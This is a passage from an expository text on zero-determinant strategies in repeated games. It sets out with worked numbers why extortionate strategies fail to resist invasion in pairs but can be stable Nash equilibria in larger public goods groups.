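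The fourth step holds even though the mutant loses every game, because selection acts on a player's average payoff over all opponents, and each extortioner rarely plays the mutant. Suppose one ALLC player joins 99 of these extortioners, in the game with r = 1.6 and c = 1, and everyone plays everyone else. The ALLC player earns 0.33 in each game. Each extortioner earns 0.67 against the ALLC player and nothing in its 98 other games, for an average of 0.007.

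### Four mutants among extortioners

These extortioners have a slope s of 0.5 (χ = 2). They cooperate with an ALLC mutant in two rounds out of three, so the mutant earns 2/3 × 0.6 − 1/3 × 0.2 = 1/3. An ALLD mutant earns zero, as the residents do.

A WSLS mutant's payoff depends on how often each of the four possible outcomes occurs. The table shows what follows each outcome.

| Last round | WSLS player's next move | Extortioner's chance of cooperating | Next round | Long-run share of rounds |
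|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Cooperate | 2/3 | Both cooperate (2/3) or only WSLS cooperates (1/3) | 0 |
| Only WSLS cooperated | Defect | 2/3 | Only the extortioner cooperates (2/3) or both defect (1/3) | 3/8 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | Defect | 0 | Both defect | 1/4 |
| Both defected | Cooperate | 0 | Only WSLS cooperates | 3/8 |

Mutual cooperation ends with probability 1/3 in each round and never resumes, so its long-run share is zero. After that, the WSLS player cooperates alone in the round after every mutual defection and at no other time, so these two outcomes are equally common. Two thirds of the rounds in which WSLS cooperates alone are followed by a round in which only the extortioner cooperates. The long-run shares are therefore 3/8 for WSLS cooperating alone, 1/4 for the extortioner cooperating alone, and 3/8 for mutual defection. The WSLS player earns an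 average of 3/8 × (−0.2) + 1/4 × 0.8 = 1/8 per round, and the extortioner earns twice as much.

In the long run, this extortioner cooperates two thirds as often as its partner. Any mutant that cooperates with it in a fraction q of rounds therefore loses 0.2q through its own cooperation and gains 0.8 × 2q/3 from the extortioner's, for an average payoff of q/3 per round.

| Mutant | Share of rounds in which it cooperates (q) | Mutant earns | Extortioner earns against it | How a lone mutant spreads |
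|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | Selection |
| WSLS | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 | Selection |
| Tit-for-Tat | 0 | 0 | 0 | Drift |
| ALLD | 0 | 0 | 0 | Drift |

Selection thus favours any mutant that keeps cooperating at some positive rate. Since extortioners never restart cooperation after mutual defection, the mutant must either avoid mutual defection, as ALLC does, or cooperate after it, as WSLS does. Tit-for-Tat does neither, but two Tit-for-Tat players can cooperate with each other, so selection begins to favour them once drift has produced a few. ALLD players and extortioners earn zero against each other, and ALLD players also earn zero among themselves, so selection never favours one of these two strategies over the other.

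Harsher extortion shrinks the mutant's advantage without removing it. The table applies Hilbe and colleagues' payoff formulas to the same game.

| χ | ALLC mutant earns | WSLS mutant earns | Extortioner earns against ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.125 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.143 | 0.059 | 0.714 |
| 10 | 0.073 | 0.031 | 0.732 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.748 |

At χ = 100, an ALLC mutant earns only one hundredth of what its opponent earns, but the residents earn zero from one another, so the mutant still spreads in a large enough population, though more slowly.

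### Prisoner's Dilemmas that are not public goods games

These numbers come from a game in which T + S = R + P, but the argument does not need that condition. When an extortioner plays an ALLC mutant, every round ends either in mutual cooperation, where both earn more than P, or in one-sided defection, where the mutant earns S, which is less than P. The average payoffs therefore lie on the straight segment between these two outcomes. The extortioner's line rises from mutual defection less steeply than the diagonal, so it crosses the segment where both players earn more than P. The resident extortioners earn only P from one another, so the mutant invades.

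Adami and Hintze showed this for Axelrod's payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), which do not satisfy the condition. An extortioner's opponent can earn as much as (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ), which is 1.91 for χ = 3 and 1.03 for χ = 100, while two extortioners earn 1 each. This maximum approaches 1 as χ grows but exceeds 1 for every finite χ, so no extortioner with a finite χ can be an ESS.

### Adami and Hintze's simulations

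Adami and Hintze's evidence about extortioners is the algebra above, while their simulations tested an equalizer, a ZD strategy that fixes the opponent's payoff. The equalizer cooperates with probabilities (0.99, 0.97; 0.02, 0.01) and holds every opponent, including a copy of itself, to 2 points per round. A lone mutant therefore always earns the same as the residents, so the second line of the ESS condition applies, and the equalizer survives if it earns more from the mutant than the mutant earns from its own kind.

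| Opponent | Equalizer earns against it | Opponent earns against its own kind | Winner in a population |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 0.75 | 1 | ALLD |
| WSLS, which Adami and Hintze call Pavlov | 2.45 | 3 | WSLS |
| A generous probabilistic cooperator | 2.125 | 2.11 | Equalizer |
| ALLC | 3.67 | 3 | Equalizer |

The equalizer beats WSLS 2.45 to 2 when they meet, but WSLS players earn 3 from one another. Adami and Hintze traced the two strategies' shares of the population with the replicator equation, in which a strategy grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. WSLS drove the equalizer to extinction from every starting point they tried, including populations that were 90 percent equalizers.

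The replicator equation assumes an infinite population and long-run average payoffs. To check whether these assumptions mattered, Adami and Hintze also simulated 1,024 individual players. In each time step, every player made one move against each of eight randomly chosen opponents, and 0.1 percent of the population died and was replaced by offspring of the more successful players. Two players stayed matched for about 500 moves on average. Adami and Hintze ran the simulation 40 times starting with 40 percent equalizers and 40 times starting with 60 percent. The average trajectories closely followed the equation.

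In another set of runs, Adami and Hintze let the probabilities mutate, each with a one percent chance. They started with a population of equalizers and followed it for about 500 generations. The population evolved into the generous cooperator in the table, although the equalizer defeats that strategy when there are no mutations. This happened because a ZD strategy has to satisfy exact equations, so a random mutation nearly always produces a non-ZD strategy. Even a ZD strategy that beats its rivals can be lost, because its descendants stop playing it. Extortioners have this problem as well as low payoffs against one another.

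### From defection to cooperation by way of extortion

What replaces extortioners depends on which mutants are available. ALLC players cannot replace them entirely, since an extortioner earns more than an ALLC player once most opponents are ALLC. In the example above, the population settles at five sixths ALLC and one sixth extortioners, where both strategies earn 0.56. An ALLD mutant could invade this mixture because it would earn 0.67. A WSLS mutant could too, earning 0.60 if, as Hilbe and colleagues assume, WSLS sometimes exploits ALLC and so averages 0.7 against it. Hilbe and colleagues say that Tit-for-Tat can also invade such a mixture, but their payoff formulas give it only 0.50.

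WSLS can replace extortioners completely because it earns more than they do in any mix of the two strategies. It earns 0.125 against an extortioner, where another extortioner would earn zero, and 0.6 against a WSLS player, where an extortioner would earn 0.25. Hilbe and colleagues also found that, among the five strategies they compared (extortion, ALLC, ALLD, Tit-for-Tat and WSLS), no Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed, includes extortioners.

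Extortioners can still affect which strategies a population ends up with. Hilbe and colleagues simulated finite populations in which players occasionally try a new strategy and otherwise tend to copy players with higher payoffs. In their game, a cooperator loses 1 and the partner gains 3, so each player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. With only ALLD and WSLS available, the population consisted mostly of defectors, whatever its size. A lone WSLS player among defectors keeps trying to cooperate and earns −0.5 per round. In a large population, WSLS players do better than defectors only when they make up more than half of it.

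Adding extortioners with χ = 2 let the population move from defection to WSLS. Extortioners earn the same as defectors, so they can replace defectors by drift. A WSLS player who then appears among the extortioners earns 0.42 per round while the extortioners earn almost nothing, so selection carries the population to WSLS. In reasonably large populations, this route made WSLS the most common strategy, although extortioners were never the most common. Tit-for-Tat provided a slightly better route than extortioners did. Adding ALLC made little difference.

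Hilbe and colleagues call extortioners catalysts for cooperation because they help start a change and then disappear. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, found a similar sequence in a model where a population's strategy changes gradually. In large populations, extortioners appeared briefly during the move from selfish strategies to compliant (generous) ones. The compliant strategies could then be subverted, and the process ran in cycles.

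### The exception for very small populations

A player never plays against itself, which matters a great deal in a small population. Suppose a population of M players consists of one mutant and M − 1 extortioners. If the mutant earns y in each game, every extortioner earns χy from its game with the mutant and nothing from its games with the M − 2 other extortioners, for an average of χy/(M − 1). The mutant earns more than the extortioners only if M is greater than 1 + χ. With χ = 2, the mutant ties with the extortioners in a population of three and earns more than they do in any larger population.

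By the same formula, extortioners with χ = 100 would do slightly better than a lone WSLS mutant in a population of 100, averaging 0.00334 to the mutant's 0.00331. If drift produces a second WSLS player, the two cooperate with each other and score higher than the extortioners.

Hilbe and colleagues also let mutants adopt any memory-one strategy at random, rather than one from a fixed set, and followed ten million mutants for populations of 2 to 100 players. They measured how much time the population spent near extortionate strategies and compared this with the time expected if payoffs had no effect. Selection favoured extortioners only in very small populations. With these parameters, once the population exceeded about ten players, players came to resemble WSLS, cooperating mainly after both had made the same move, and average payoffs rose.

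### Why generous strategies replace extortionate ones

WSLS is not a ZD strategy, so its success doesn't show whether any ZD strategy can survive in a population. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) found that generous ZD strategies, whose baseline is mutual cooperation, can survive.

When the extortioner used so far meets the generous strategy with the same slope of 0.5, the extortioner's rule sets the generous player's payoff at half the extortioner's. The generous player's rule sets the extortioner's payoff at 0.3 plus half the generous player's. The only payoffs that satisfy both rules are 0.4 for the extortioner and 0.2 for the generous player.

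| | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| Extortioner earns | 0 | 0.4 |
| Generous player earns | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The generous player scores 0.2 less than the extortioner when they play each other, but against either type of opponent it earns 0.2 more than an extortioner would. In a large population, its average payoff is therefore higher whether it is rare or common. It can earn something from extortioners because it cooperates with probability 0.3 after mutual defection, which restarts cooperation, whereas two extortioners would keep defecting.

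Stewart and Plotkin asked which ZD strategies can withstand every possible mutant in a finite population of N players. They call a strategy evolutionarily robust if no single mutant has more than a 1 in N chance of eventually replacing it, which is the chance a neutral mutant would have. They assumed that T + S = R + P and that selection is weak, meaning that payoffs only slightly influence who copies whom. Under these assumptions, the robust ZD strategies are exactly the generous ones with a slope of at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1) and below 1. This minimum is 0.58 in a population of 10, 0.51 in a population of 100, and close to one half in a very large population.

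The reason for the minimum is that a player can be too generous. The most threatening mutant takes advantage of generous residents while cooperating fully with its own kind:

1. The mutant earns 0.6 from other mutants and 0.6 − d from a resident, where d is some positive amount. No mutant can earn more than 0.6 from a generous player.
2. The enforced relation leaves the resident with 0.6 − d/s in that game. Since s is below 1, the resident loses more than the mutant does.
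3. While mutants are rare, residents are ahead, because they earn 0.6 in nearly all of their games. As mutants become more common, the residents' larger losses count for more.
4. Under weak selection in a large population, a mutant's chance of taking over exceeds 1 in N only if its average payoff would be higher when it makes up a third of the population. At that point, mutants average 0.6 − 2d/3 and residents 0.6 − d/(3s).
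5. The residents do at least as well if s is one half or more.

The example above has a slope of exactly 0.5, which is just below the minimum for a finite population. It beats extortioners but might not withstand a mutant designed to exploit it.

Stewart and Plotkin also proved that no ZD strategy with a baseline below the mutual cooperation payoff, R, is robust once the population has more than two members. A robust generous strategy can always replace it with the help of selection. This result applies to extortioners and to equalizers that hold opponents below R. The generous strategies are robust even against mutants that remember more than one round, because the proof requires only that two mutants average no more than R from each other.

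In simulations, Stewart and Plotkin started 1,000 populations of 100 players with extortionate strategies of various slopes and allowed only ZD mutants. On average, the baseline moved from the payoff for mutual defection to the payoff for mutual cooperation. When they allowed any memory-one strategy, large populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance, and less time than expected near the extortionate ones. This is compatible with Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund's earlier finding that selection does not favour ZD strategies as a class, because the robust generous strategies are a small part of that class.

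WSLS does not meet Stewart and Plotkin's standard, and they found a strategy that can replace it with the help of selection. Generous players limit the gap between their own payoff and an opponent's, whereas WSLS players can fall much further behind. But generous strategies did not always win in simulated contests with the classic strategies. The winner depended on population size, the mutation rate and which other strategies were present, and defectors tended to dominate the smallest populations.

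Robustness also does not protect against drift. ALLC players can become common by chance among generous players and allow defectors to invade, as they can among Tit-for-Tat players.

### Extortioners who recognise one another

The instability argument assumes that extortioners treat one another as they treat everyone else. Adami and Hintze considered what would happen if ZD players carried a visible tag and cooperated with anyone who had it. In the example with r = 1.6, tagged extortioners would earn 0.6 from one another. An untagged mutant could earn at most 1/3 from them, by always cooperating, so it could not invade.

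Adami and Hintze again used the equalizer in their calculations, with Axelrod's payoffs. Tagged equalizers earn 3 from one another and 0.75 from defectors, while defectors earn 2 from equalizers and 1 from one another. Each strategy can resist the other once it is common, and the tagged equalizers win if they start with more than 20 percent of the population. Tagged extortioners would not need such a large initial share. They hold defectors to the mutual-defection payoff, so even a few extortioners would have an advantage from their games with one another.

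This protection lasts only while nobody else has a similar ability. If the rivals can also recognise their own kind, and cooperate with one another while defecting against the tagged equalizers, the equalizers win only if they make up more than 69 percent of the population. Imitation is a more direct threat, because a defector who copied the tag would earn 0.8 from each tagged extortioner in the example, while the extortioners earn only 0.6 from one another. Adami and Hintze therefore expected any advantage from recognition to be short-lived.

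Players could also recognise one another by how they play, without a tag, but this requires remembering more than the last round. Press and Dyson had shown that a longer memory gives a player no advantage against a fixed memory-one opponent, but in a population a strategy's payoff against its own copies matters too. A player with a longer memory can use a sequence of moves to identify a copy and then cooperate with it. Adami and Hintze suggested that such a strategy could extort others and still do well in a population, though mutants might imitate the sequence.

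Knight and colleagues found strategies of roughly this kind in their tournament. The highest-scoring strategies, which computer programs had trained to maximise their scores, behaved extortionately towards many weak opponents but did not extort one another. The top strategy averaged 2.94 points per round, although it outscored its opponent in only 23 percent of matches. The extortioner with χ = 2 outscored its opponent in 85 percent of matches but averaged only 1.82 points. When the strategies competed under the replicator equation, starting from equal shares, the two with the highest scores became the two most common. The highest-scoring strategies are not strictly extortionate, because a ZD extortioner enforces the same relation on every opponent.

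### Did Press and Dyson show the opposite?

The title of Press and Dyson's paper says that the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that "dominate any evolutionary opponent". This doesn't contradict the results above, which concern populations. Press and Dyson studied one extortioner with a fixed strategy against one "evolutionary" opponent, meaning a player who adjusts strategy during the game to get a higher payoff. In evolutionary game theory, players need not adjust at all, and the population changes because some strategies gain users at the expense of others.

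"Dominate" also has two meanings, as Hilbe and colleagues point out. Press and Dyson meant that the extortioner earns more than the opponent. In ordinary game theory, one strategy dominates another if it earns at least as much as the other would, whatever the opponent does. Extortion fails this test against each of the following opponents in the example:

| Opponent | Extortioner earns | A better strategy earns |
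|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 0.67 | 0.80 (ALLD) |
| WSLS | 0.25 | 0.60 (WSLS) |
| Extortioner | 0 | 0.33 (ALLC) |

In a large population, a strategy's survival depends only on how its payoff compares with those of other strategies. Players imitate those with high payoffs, so they are more likely to imitate a cooperator who earns 0.33 than an extortioner who earns almost nothing, even if the extortioner won the game between them.

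Press and Dyson showed that an extortioner's partner does best by cooperating fully, which helps explain why extortioners are unstable. In a population of extortioners, a mutant who cooperates fully earns more than one who does not, and more than the extortioners earn from one another. The incentive to cooperate that makes extortion profitable against a single learner therefore also makes such a population easy to invade.

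The two settings are the same when the population has only two players, because an extortioner then never meets another extortioner and always earns at least as much as its rival. In larger populations, extortioners can also avoid one another if they play only against members of a separate population, which greatly improves their prospects.

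## When extortioners can resist invasion in a public goods game

A mutant in a population of extortioners faces one of them at a time in a two-player game, but n − 1 of them at once in an n-player public goods game. In the larger game, each extortioner enforces its payoff relation against all its co-players together, including the other extortioners. In 2014, Pan and colleagues left open how this affects stability. They expected the problem to be more complicated than in the two-player game, and suggested starting with ALLC, ALLD and WSLS as relatively easy cases.

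Hilbe and colleagues gave a general answer the same year in their work on alliances, which are sets of players who agree to use the same ZD strategy. They asked when the last player in a group does best to join an alliance of the other n − 1. This is the same as asking whether a lone mutant can earn more than the residents earn among themselves.

### What a lone mutant earns

Suppose a group has n − 1 residents who use an extortionate strategy with slope s, and one mutant who may use any strategy. Mutual defection gives a payoff of zero, so the baseline is zero.

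1. Each resident holds its co-players' average payoff to s times its own. Its n − 1 co-players together therefore earn (n − 1)s times what it earns.
2. Adding the resident's own payoff, the whole group earns 1 + (n − 1)s times what that resident earns. This is true of every resident, so all of them earn the same amount, x.
3. The co-players of any one resident are n − 2 other residents, who earn (n − 2)x between them, and the mutant, who gets whatever remains of (n − 1)s × x.

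This gives

**mutant's payoff = [(n − 1)s − (n − 2)] × x**

Every contribution raises the group's total payoff by (r − 1)c, so neither the total nor x can fall below zero. The sign of the bracket therefore determines whether a mutant can gain. If s is at most (n − 2)/(n − 1), the bracket is zero or negative, and no mutant can earn more than zero, which is what residents earn from one another. If s is higher, the bracket is positive, and a mutant who keeps contributing earns more than zero.

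The second step also explains why group size matters so much. Each extortioner takes a fixed share, 1/(1 + (n − 1)s), of the group's total gain. Only one player takes such a share in a pair, but n − 1 players do in a larger group, and their shares can add up to more than the whole gain. The table shows this for a slope of 0.5.

| Group size | Share taken by each extortioner | Share taken by all extortioners | Left for the mutant |
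|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 120% | −20% |
| 8 | 22% | 156% | −56% |

Each extortioner takes a smaller share as the group grows, but there are more extortioners. In a group of four, the three extortioners together get 120 percent of the gain from all contributions, and the mutant's loss covers the extra 20 percent. The mutant can avoid this loss only by not contributing, but then there is no gain to divide.

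An extortioner rewards its co-players for contributing, but they all share the reward. In a pair, the mutant is the only co-player and receives the whole reward. In a group of four with one mutant, most of the reward goes to the other two extortioners, who also benefit from the contributions that the mutant induces.

### The general result

Hilbe and colleagues state the result as Proposition 4, which covers ZD strategies with any baseline l. It applies to every social dilemma in which the group as a whole does best when everyone cooperates and worst when everyone defects. Both are true of the public goods game. The proposition uses the bracket above, which they call the effective slope and write as

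s_A = (n − 1)s − (n − 2)

With a baseline other than zero, the same derivation applies to the players' surpluses over l. The mutant's surplus is s_A times a resident's surplus. A ZD strategy is then a Nash equilibrium if and only if one of the following is true:

1. s_A is zero. The n − 1 residents together act as an equalizer, and the mutant earns l whatever it does.
2. s_A is positive and l is the payoff for mutual cooperation. The residents are together generous.
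3. s_A is negative and l is the payoff for mutual defection. Hilbe and colleagues call such residents selfish.

These conditions are sufficient because a deviator cannot gain in any of the three cases. If the residents are equalizers, a deviator cannot change its own payoff. If they are generous, a deviator could earn more than the mutual-cooperation payoff only if the residents did too, because s_A is positive. The group would then earn more than it does under full cooperation, which is impossible. If they are selfish, a deviator could earn more than the mutual-defection payoff only if the residents earned so much less than that payoff that the group's total fell below its minimum, which is also impossible.

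To show that no other ZD strategy is a Nash equilibrium, Hilbe and colleagues let the deviator use a ZD strategy of its own, with baseline l′ and slope s′ below 1. The deviator and the residents then each enforce a linear relation. Solving the two equations together gives the deviator's advantage over the residents' usual payoff:

(l′ − l) × s_A(1 − s′)/(1 − s_A s′)

The denominator is positive here, so the advantage has the same sign as (l′ − l) × s_A. If s_A is positive and the residents' baseline is below the mutual-cooperation payoff, a deviator with a higher baseline gains. If s_A is negative and the residents' baseline is above the mutual-defection payoff, a deviator with a lower baseline gains. Only the three cases in the proposition leave no profitable deviation of this kind.

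The sufficiency argument is unusually general because it holds however the deviator chooses its moves. The deviator may remember the whole history, randomise or know exactly what strategy the residents use. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026) point out in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* that verifying a Nash equilibrium in a repeated game means considering uncountably many deviations. For memory-one strategies, earlier results reduce these to a finite list, because some deterministic memory-one strategy is always a best reply. A ZD strategy needs no such list because the relation it enforces limits what any deviator can earn.

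The conditions do not depend on the convergence factor φ either, so an extortioner who rarely changes its move is as stable as one who reacts strongly to every round if both enforce the same slope.

Extortionate strategies are Nash equilibria if their slope is at most a certain threshold, and generous strategies are if their slope is at least that threshold. The threshold is 2/3 in a group of four and rises with the group size n, so larger groups allow a wider range of slopes for stable extortion and a narrower range for stable generosity. Hilbe and colleagues (2015) reach the same limit by directly calculating what a lone defector earns among generous players. The defector gains if n exceeds (2 − s)/(1 − s), where s is the slope. This limit is 6 for a slope of 0.8, so generous players with that slope are stable in groups of up to six, and extortioners in groups of six or more.

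### Why no two-player extortioner qualifies

With n = 2, the threshold (n − 2)/(n − 1) is zero and s_A equals s. An extortionate strategy has a positive slope by definition, so s_A is positive, and its baseline is the mutual-defection payoff, so it fails all three conditions. As χ = 1/s increases, the slope approaches the threshold but never reaches it, so harsher extortion in a pair shrinks the mutant's advantage without removing it.

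Lesigang and colleagues confirm this with a different method. They study two-player games in which each player's payoff is the sum of two parts, one depending only on the player's own action and the other only on the opponent's. A Prisoner's Dilemma has this property when T + S = R + P. They consider reactive strategies, which respond only to the opponent's last move. A reactive strategy that defects against itself is a Nash equilibrium only if an opponent who always cooperates earns no more against it than one who always defects.

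In the two-player game with r = 1.6 and c = 1, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 0.2 and raises the other player's by 0.8. Suppose a resident cooperates with probability p after the opponent has cooperated and never after the opponent has defected. An opponent who always cooperates earns 0.8p − 0.2, so the resident's strategy is a Nash equilibrium only if p is at most 1/4. The reactive extortioner has p = 2/3 when χ = 2 and p = 0.259 when χ = 100. Its p stays above 1/4 for every finite χ, so it is not a Nash equilibrium.

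In the two-player game, strategies with p below 1/4 exist and are stable. If p is 0.2, a partner who always cooperates earns −0.04 while the resident earns 0.76. A partner loses by cooperating with such a player, so the two payoffs move in opposite directions and the slope is negative. The definition of extortion excludes these strategies, which are closer to ALLD.

In a group, an extortionate strategy can reward co-players for contributing together while making it unprofitable for a lone mutant to contribute. This is impossible in a pair because each player has only one co-player, so any strategy that rewards cooperation also gives a lone mutant a reason to cooperate.

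### How harsh extortion must be to be stable

The threshold would be of little interest if no single player could enforce a slope below it. In larger groups, the lowest slope that an extortioner can enforce is often well above zero, as we saw earlier. The two limits on the slope are:

- to be enforceable, at least 1 − n/((n − 1)r), or any positive slope if this number is negative
- to be stable, at most 1 − 1/(n − 1), which is another way of writing (n − 2)/(n − 1)

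The first limit is below the second when r is less than n, which is always true in a public goods game. The second limit is also above zero when n is at least three. A band of stable extortionate slopes therefore exists for every group of three or more players and every r between 1 and n. The table gives the band for r = 2.

| Group size | Lowest enforceable slope | Highest stable slope | Stable extortion factors χ | Share of extortionate slopes that are stable |
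|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2 to 4 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.5 to 3 | 1/2 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 1.17 to 2.33 | 3/4 |

Extortion is stable only if it is harsh enough, and the threshold depends on group size. In a group of four, an extortioner who takes twice the co-players' average surplus can resist a lone mutant, but one who takes 1.25 times the average cannot. In a group of eight, taking 1.25 times the average is enough. Stable extortion strategies range from near-unconditional defection to the point at which extortioners become responsive enough to reward a lone contributor.

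When r is above n/(n − 1), as it is in all three rows, the fraction of extortionate slopes that are stable is 1 − r/n. A contributor loses the same fraction of each contribution. As r approaches n, contributors lose almost nothing and few extortionate slopes are stable. With four players and r = 3.9, only one fortieth of them are.

Pairs and groups with the same r differ in the temptation to defect as well as in size, so we need to check which of the two causes the reversal. The threshold (n − 2)/(n − 1) contains n but not r, which already points to size. The comparison can also hold the private loss from contributing fixed by letting r grow with the group:

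| Group size | r | Private loss per unit contributed | Stable extortionate slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | none |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 8 | 6.4 | 0.2 | 0.82 to 0.86 |

Stable extortioners appear when a third player joins, even though the private loss from contributing is no higher than before. In both larger groups, stable slopes make up one fifth of the available extortionate slopes. A higher private loss widens the range of stable slopes but is not needed to produce it.

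Group size alone, however, does not make extortioners stable in every social dilemma. Hilbe and colleagues also analyse the volunteer's dilemma, in which at least one player must pay a cost c for every member of the group to receive a larger benefit b. Extortioners exist in this game too, but their slope must be at least 1 − c/((n − 1)b). Since c is less than b, this minimum is always above (n − 2)/(n − 1), so the stable band is empty. It is empty because a mutant who volunteers in every round earns b − c whatever the others do, which is more than defectors or extortioners earn among themselves. In the public goods game, by contrast, a lone contributor among defectors loses money, and harsh extortioners leave most of that loss uncompensated.

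### ALLC, WSLS and ALLD as lone mutants

An ALLC mutant elicits the highest possible contributions from extortioners. Suppose that r = 2 and c = 1, and that the mutant is in a group with three extortioners whose slope is 0.8. The extortioners respond to the mutant and to one another, and each contributes in 7 of every 13 rounds, or 54 percent. Each player then receives an average of 17/13 per round from the pool. After subtracting contributions of 1 for the mutant and 0.54 for each extortioner, the mutant earns 0.31 and each extortioner earns 0.77. The mutant therefore earns 0.4 times as much as an extortioner in its group, which matches the formula, but it invades because residents in other groups earn zero.

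If the slope is 0.5, each extortioner contributes in one round out of seven. The pool returns 5/7 to every player, so the mutant loses 0.29 and each extortioner in its group gains 0.57. The table also covers the group of eight and two other mutants.

| Group size | Slope | s_A | ALLC mutant earns | Each extortioner in its group earns | WSLS mutant earns | ALLD mutant earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
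| 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.29 | 0.57 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.20 | 0.49 | −0.06 | 0 |

Hilbe and colleagues' formula for ZD deviators gives the same results for ALLC, which is a ZD strategy in the public goods game. ALLC's baseline is the mutual-cooperation payoff, here 1, and its slope is the lowest that an extortioner can enforce, which is 1/3 in a group of four. Among extortioners with a slope of 0.8, the formula gives ALLC a payoff of 0.4 × (2/3)/(1 − 0.4/3), which is again 0.31.

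Counting the contributions the mutant prompts from others also shows why it fails. In a group of four, a player loses a net 0.5 by contributing and gains 0.5 when someone else contributes, so the mutant breaks even if each of its contributions leads to one more. Each leads to 1.62 when the extortioners' slope is 0.8, but to only 0.43 when the slope is 0.5. In the group of eight, a player loses a net 0.75 by contributing and gains 0.25 when someone else does, so the mutant needs three further contributions for each of its own. Extortioners with a slope of 0.8 make 2.22, which is more than in the group of four but too few for the mutant to break even.

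In general, a mutant breaks even if each contribution it makes brings n/r − 1 further contributions from the other players. In the two-player game with r = 1.6, it needs 0.25 further contributions, and the extortioner with χ = 2 makes 0.67.

The WSLS results in the table are for extortioners who ignore their own last move. After the opening rounds, the WSLS player contributes only in the round after everyone has defected. It then defects until the extortioners stop contributing, and contributes again. It contributes in 31 percent of rounds in the group of four with a slope of 0.8, in 42 percent with a slope of 0.5, and in 29 percent in the group of eight. A different φ would change these percentages but not the sign of the mutant's payoff.

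This is because the extortioners' contribution rate is proportional to the mutant's. Whatever its strategy, a lone mutant earns its long-run contribution rate times what an ALLC mutant would earn. It therefore does best by contributing in every round among mild extortioners, and by contributing so rarely that its long-run rate is zero among harsh ones. Attempts to restart cooperation allow WSLS and generous players to invade two-player extortioners, but among harsh extortioners in the public goods game they only add to a mutant's losses. For example, a generous mutant with a slope of 0.5 loses 0.2 per round among three extortioners with the same slope.

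An ALLD mutant's contribution rate is zero, so it earns zero in every row of the table. It can spread only by drift, as in the two-player game.

Mild extortioners can still resist a contributing mutant in a very small population, as in the two-player game, because a large fraction of residents then share a group with the mutant and profit from it. If groups form at random in a population of M players, a resident's chance of being grouped with the mutant is (n − 1)/(M − 1). The mutant earns more than the average resident if M is greater than 1 + (n − 1)/s_A. For the group of four with a slope of 0.8, this happens in populations of nine or more. With n = 2, the expression becomes 1 + χ, the limit found earlier for pairs. Harsh extortioners do not need a small population, since a contributing mutant among them earns less than zero in a population of any size.

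### Nash equilibria but not evolutionarily stable strategies

Extortioners within the stable band are Nash equilibria but not ESSs, because ALLD earns the same payoff as they do at every step of the ESS comparison. In any group of extortioners and ALLD players, nobody restarts contributions once they have stopped, so everyone earns zero.

Like ALLD, a lone pTFT player ties with the extortioners. It always earns exactly its co-players' average, while each extortioner earns more than its own co-players' average unless that average is zero. Both conditions can hold only if everyone earns zero. A lone extortioner with a different slope also earns zero, for a similar reason. Proposition 4 does not cover whether groups containing several such mutants would break these ties.

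The proposition therefore implies that selection removes every lone mutant that contributes at a positive rate, including all those that can invade extortioners in pairs, but does not stop mutants that end up defecting along with the residents.

The residents also gain nothing from being stable, because they profit from extortion only while a contributing mutant is present, and selection tends to remove such a mutant.

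### The same threshold from gradual evolution

Proposition 4 shows which populations can resist a lone mutant, but not which of them would evolve. *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer games* (Chen, Wu and Wang, 2021) applies adaptive dynamics to populations in which all players, including mutants, use ZD strategies. This method assumes that nearly everyone uses the same strategy, and that this strategy keeps changing slightly in whichever direction would raise a lone mutant's payoff.

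Chen and colleagues describe a ZD player by a weight w instead of a slope. The player's own surplus over the baseline is w times the sum of the co-players' surpluses, whereas the slope compares the player's surplus with their average. The two measures are related by

w = 1/((n − 1)s)

so a larger weight means harsher extortion. To find the direction of change, Chen and colleagues wrote down the relation that each resident enforces and the relation that the mutant enforces, and solved them for the mutant's payoff. They then calculated how this payoff responds to a small change in the mutant's baseline or weight:

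- The weight does not change. A mutant with the residents' baseline but a different weight earns exactly the baseline, as they do.
- The baseline changes at the rate (1 − (n − 2)w)/(1 + w).

The baseline therefore rises if w is below 1/(n − 2) and falls if w is above it. Replacing w with 1/((n − 1)s) turns the second condition into s < (n − 2)/(n − 1), the same threshold as in Proposition 4. The rate itself becomes

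[(n − 1)s − (n − 2)]/[(n − 1)s + 1]

which is the share of the group's gain that extortioners leave to a lone mutant. In a group of four, it is 0.12 for a slope of 0.8 and −0.2 for a slope of 0.5. With n = 2, it is s/(s + 1), which is positive for every positive slope, so the baseline of two-player extortioners always rises.

A mutant can gain by having a lower baseline than the residents. For example, in a group of four with r = 2 and c = 1, suppose three residents have a slope of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.5, halfway between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. A mutant with the same slope and a baseline of 0.4 earns 0.52 and reduces each resident's payoff to 0.46. A mutant with a baseline of 0.6 earns 0.48, while each resident earns 0.54. Less cooperative mutants therefore spread, and the process repeats until the baseline reaches the mutual-defection payoff. With a slope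 of 0.8, a mutant gains by raising the baseline instead, and the population moves towards full cooperation.

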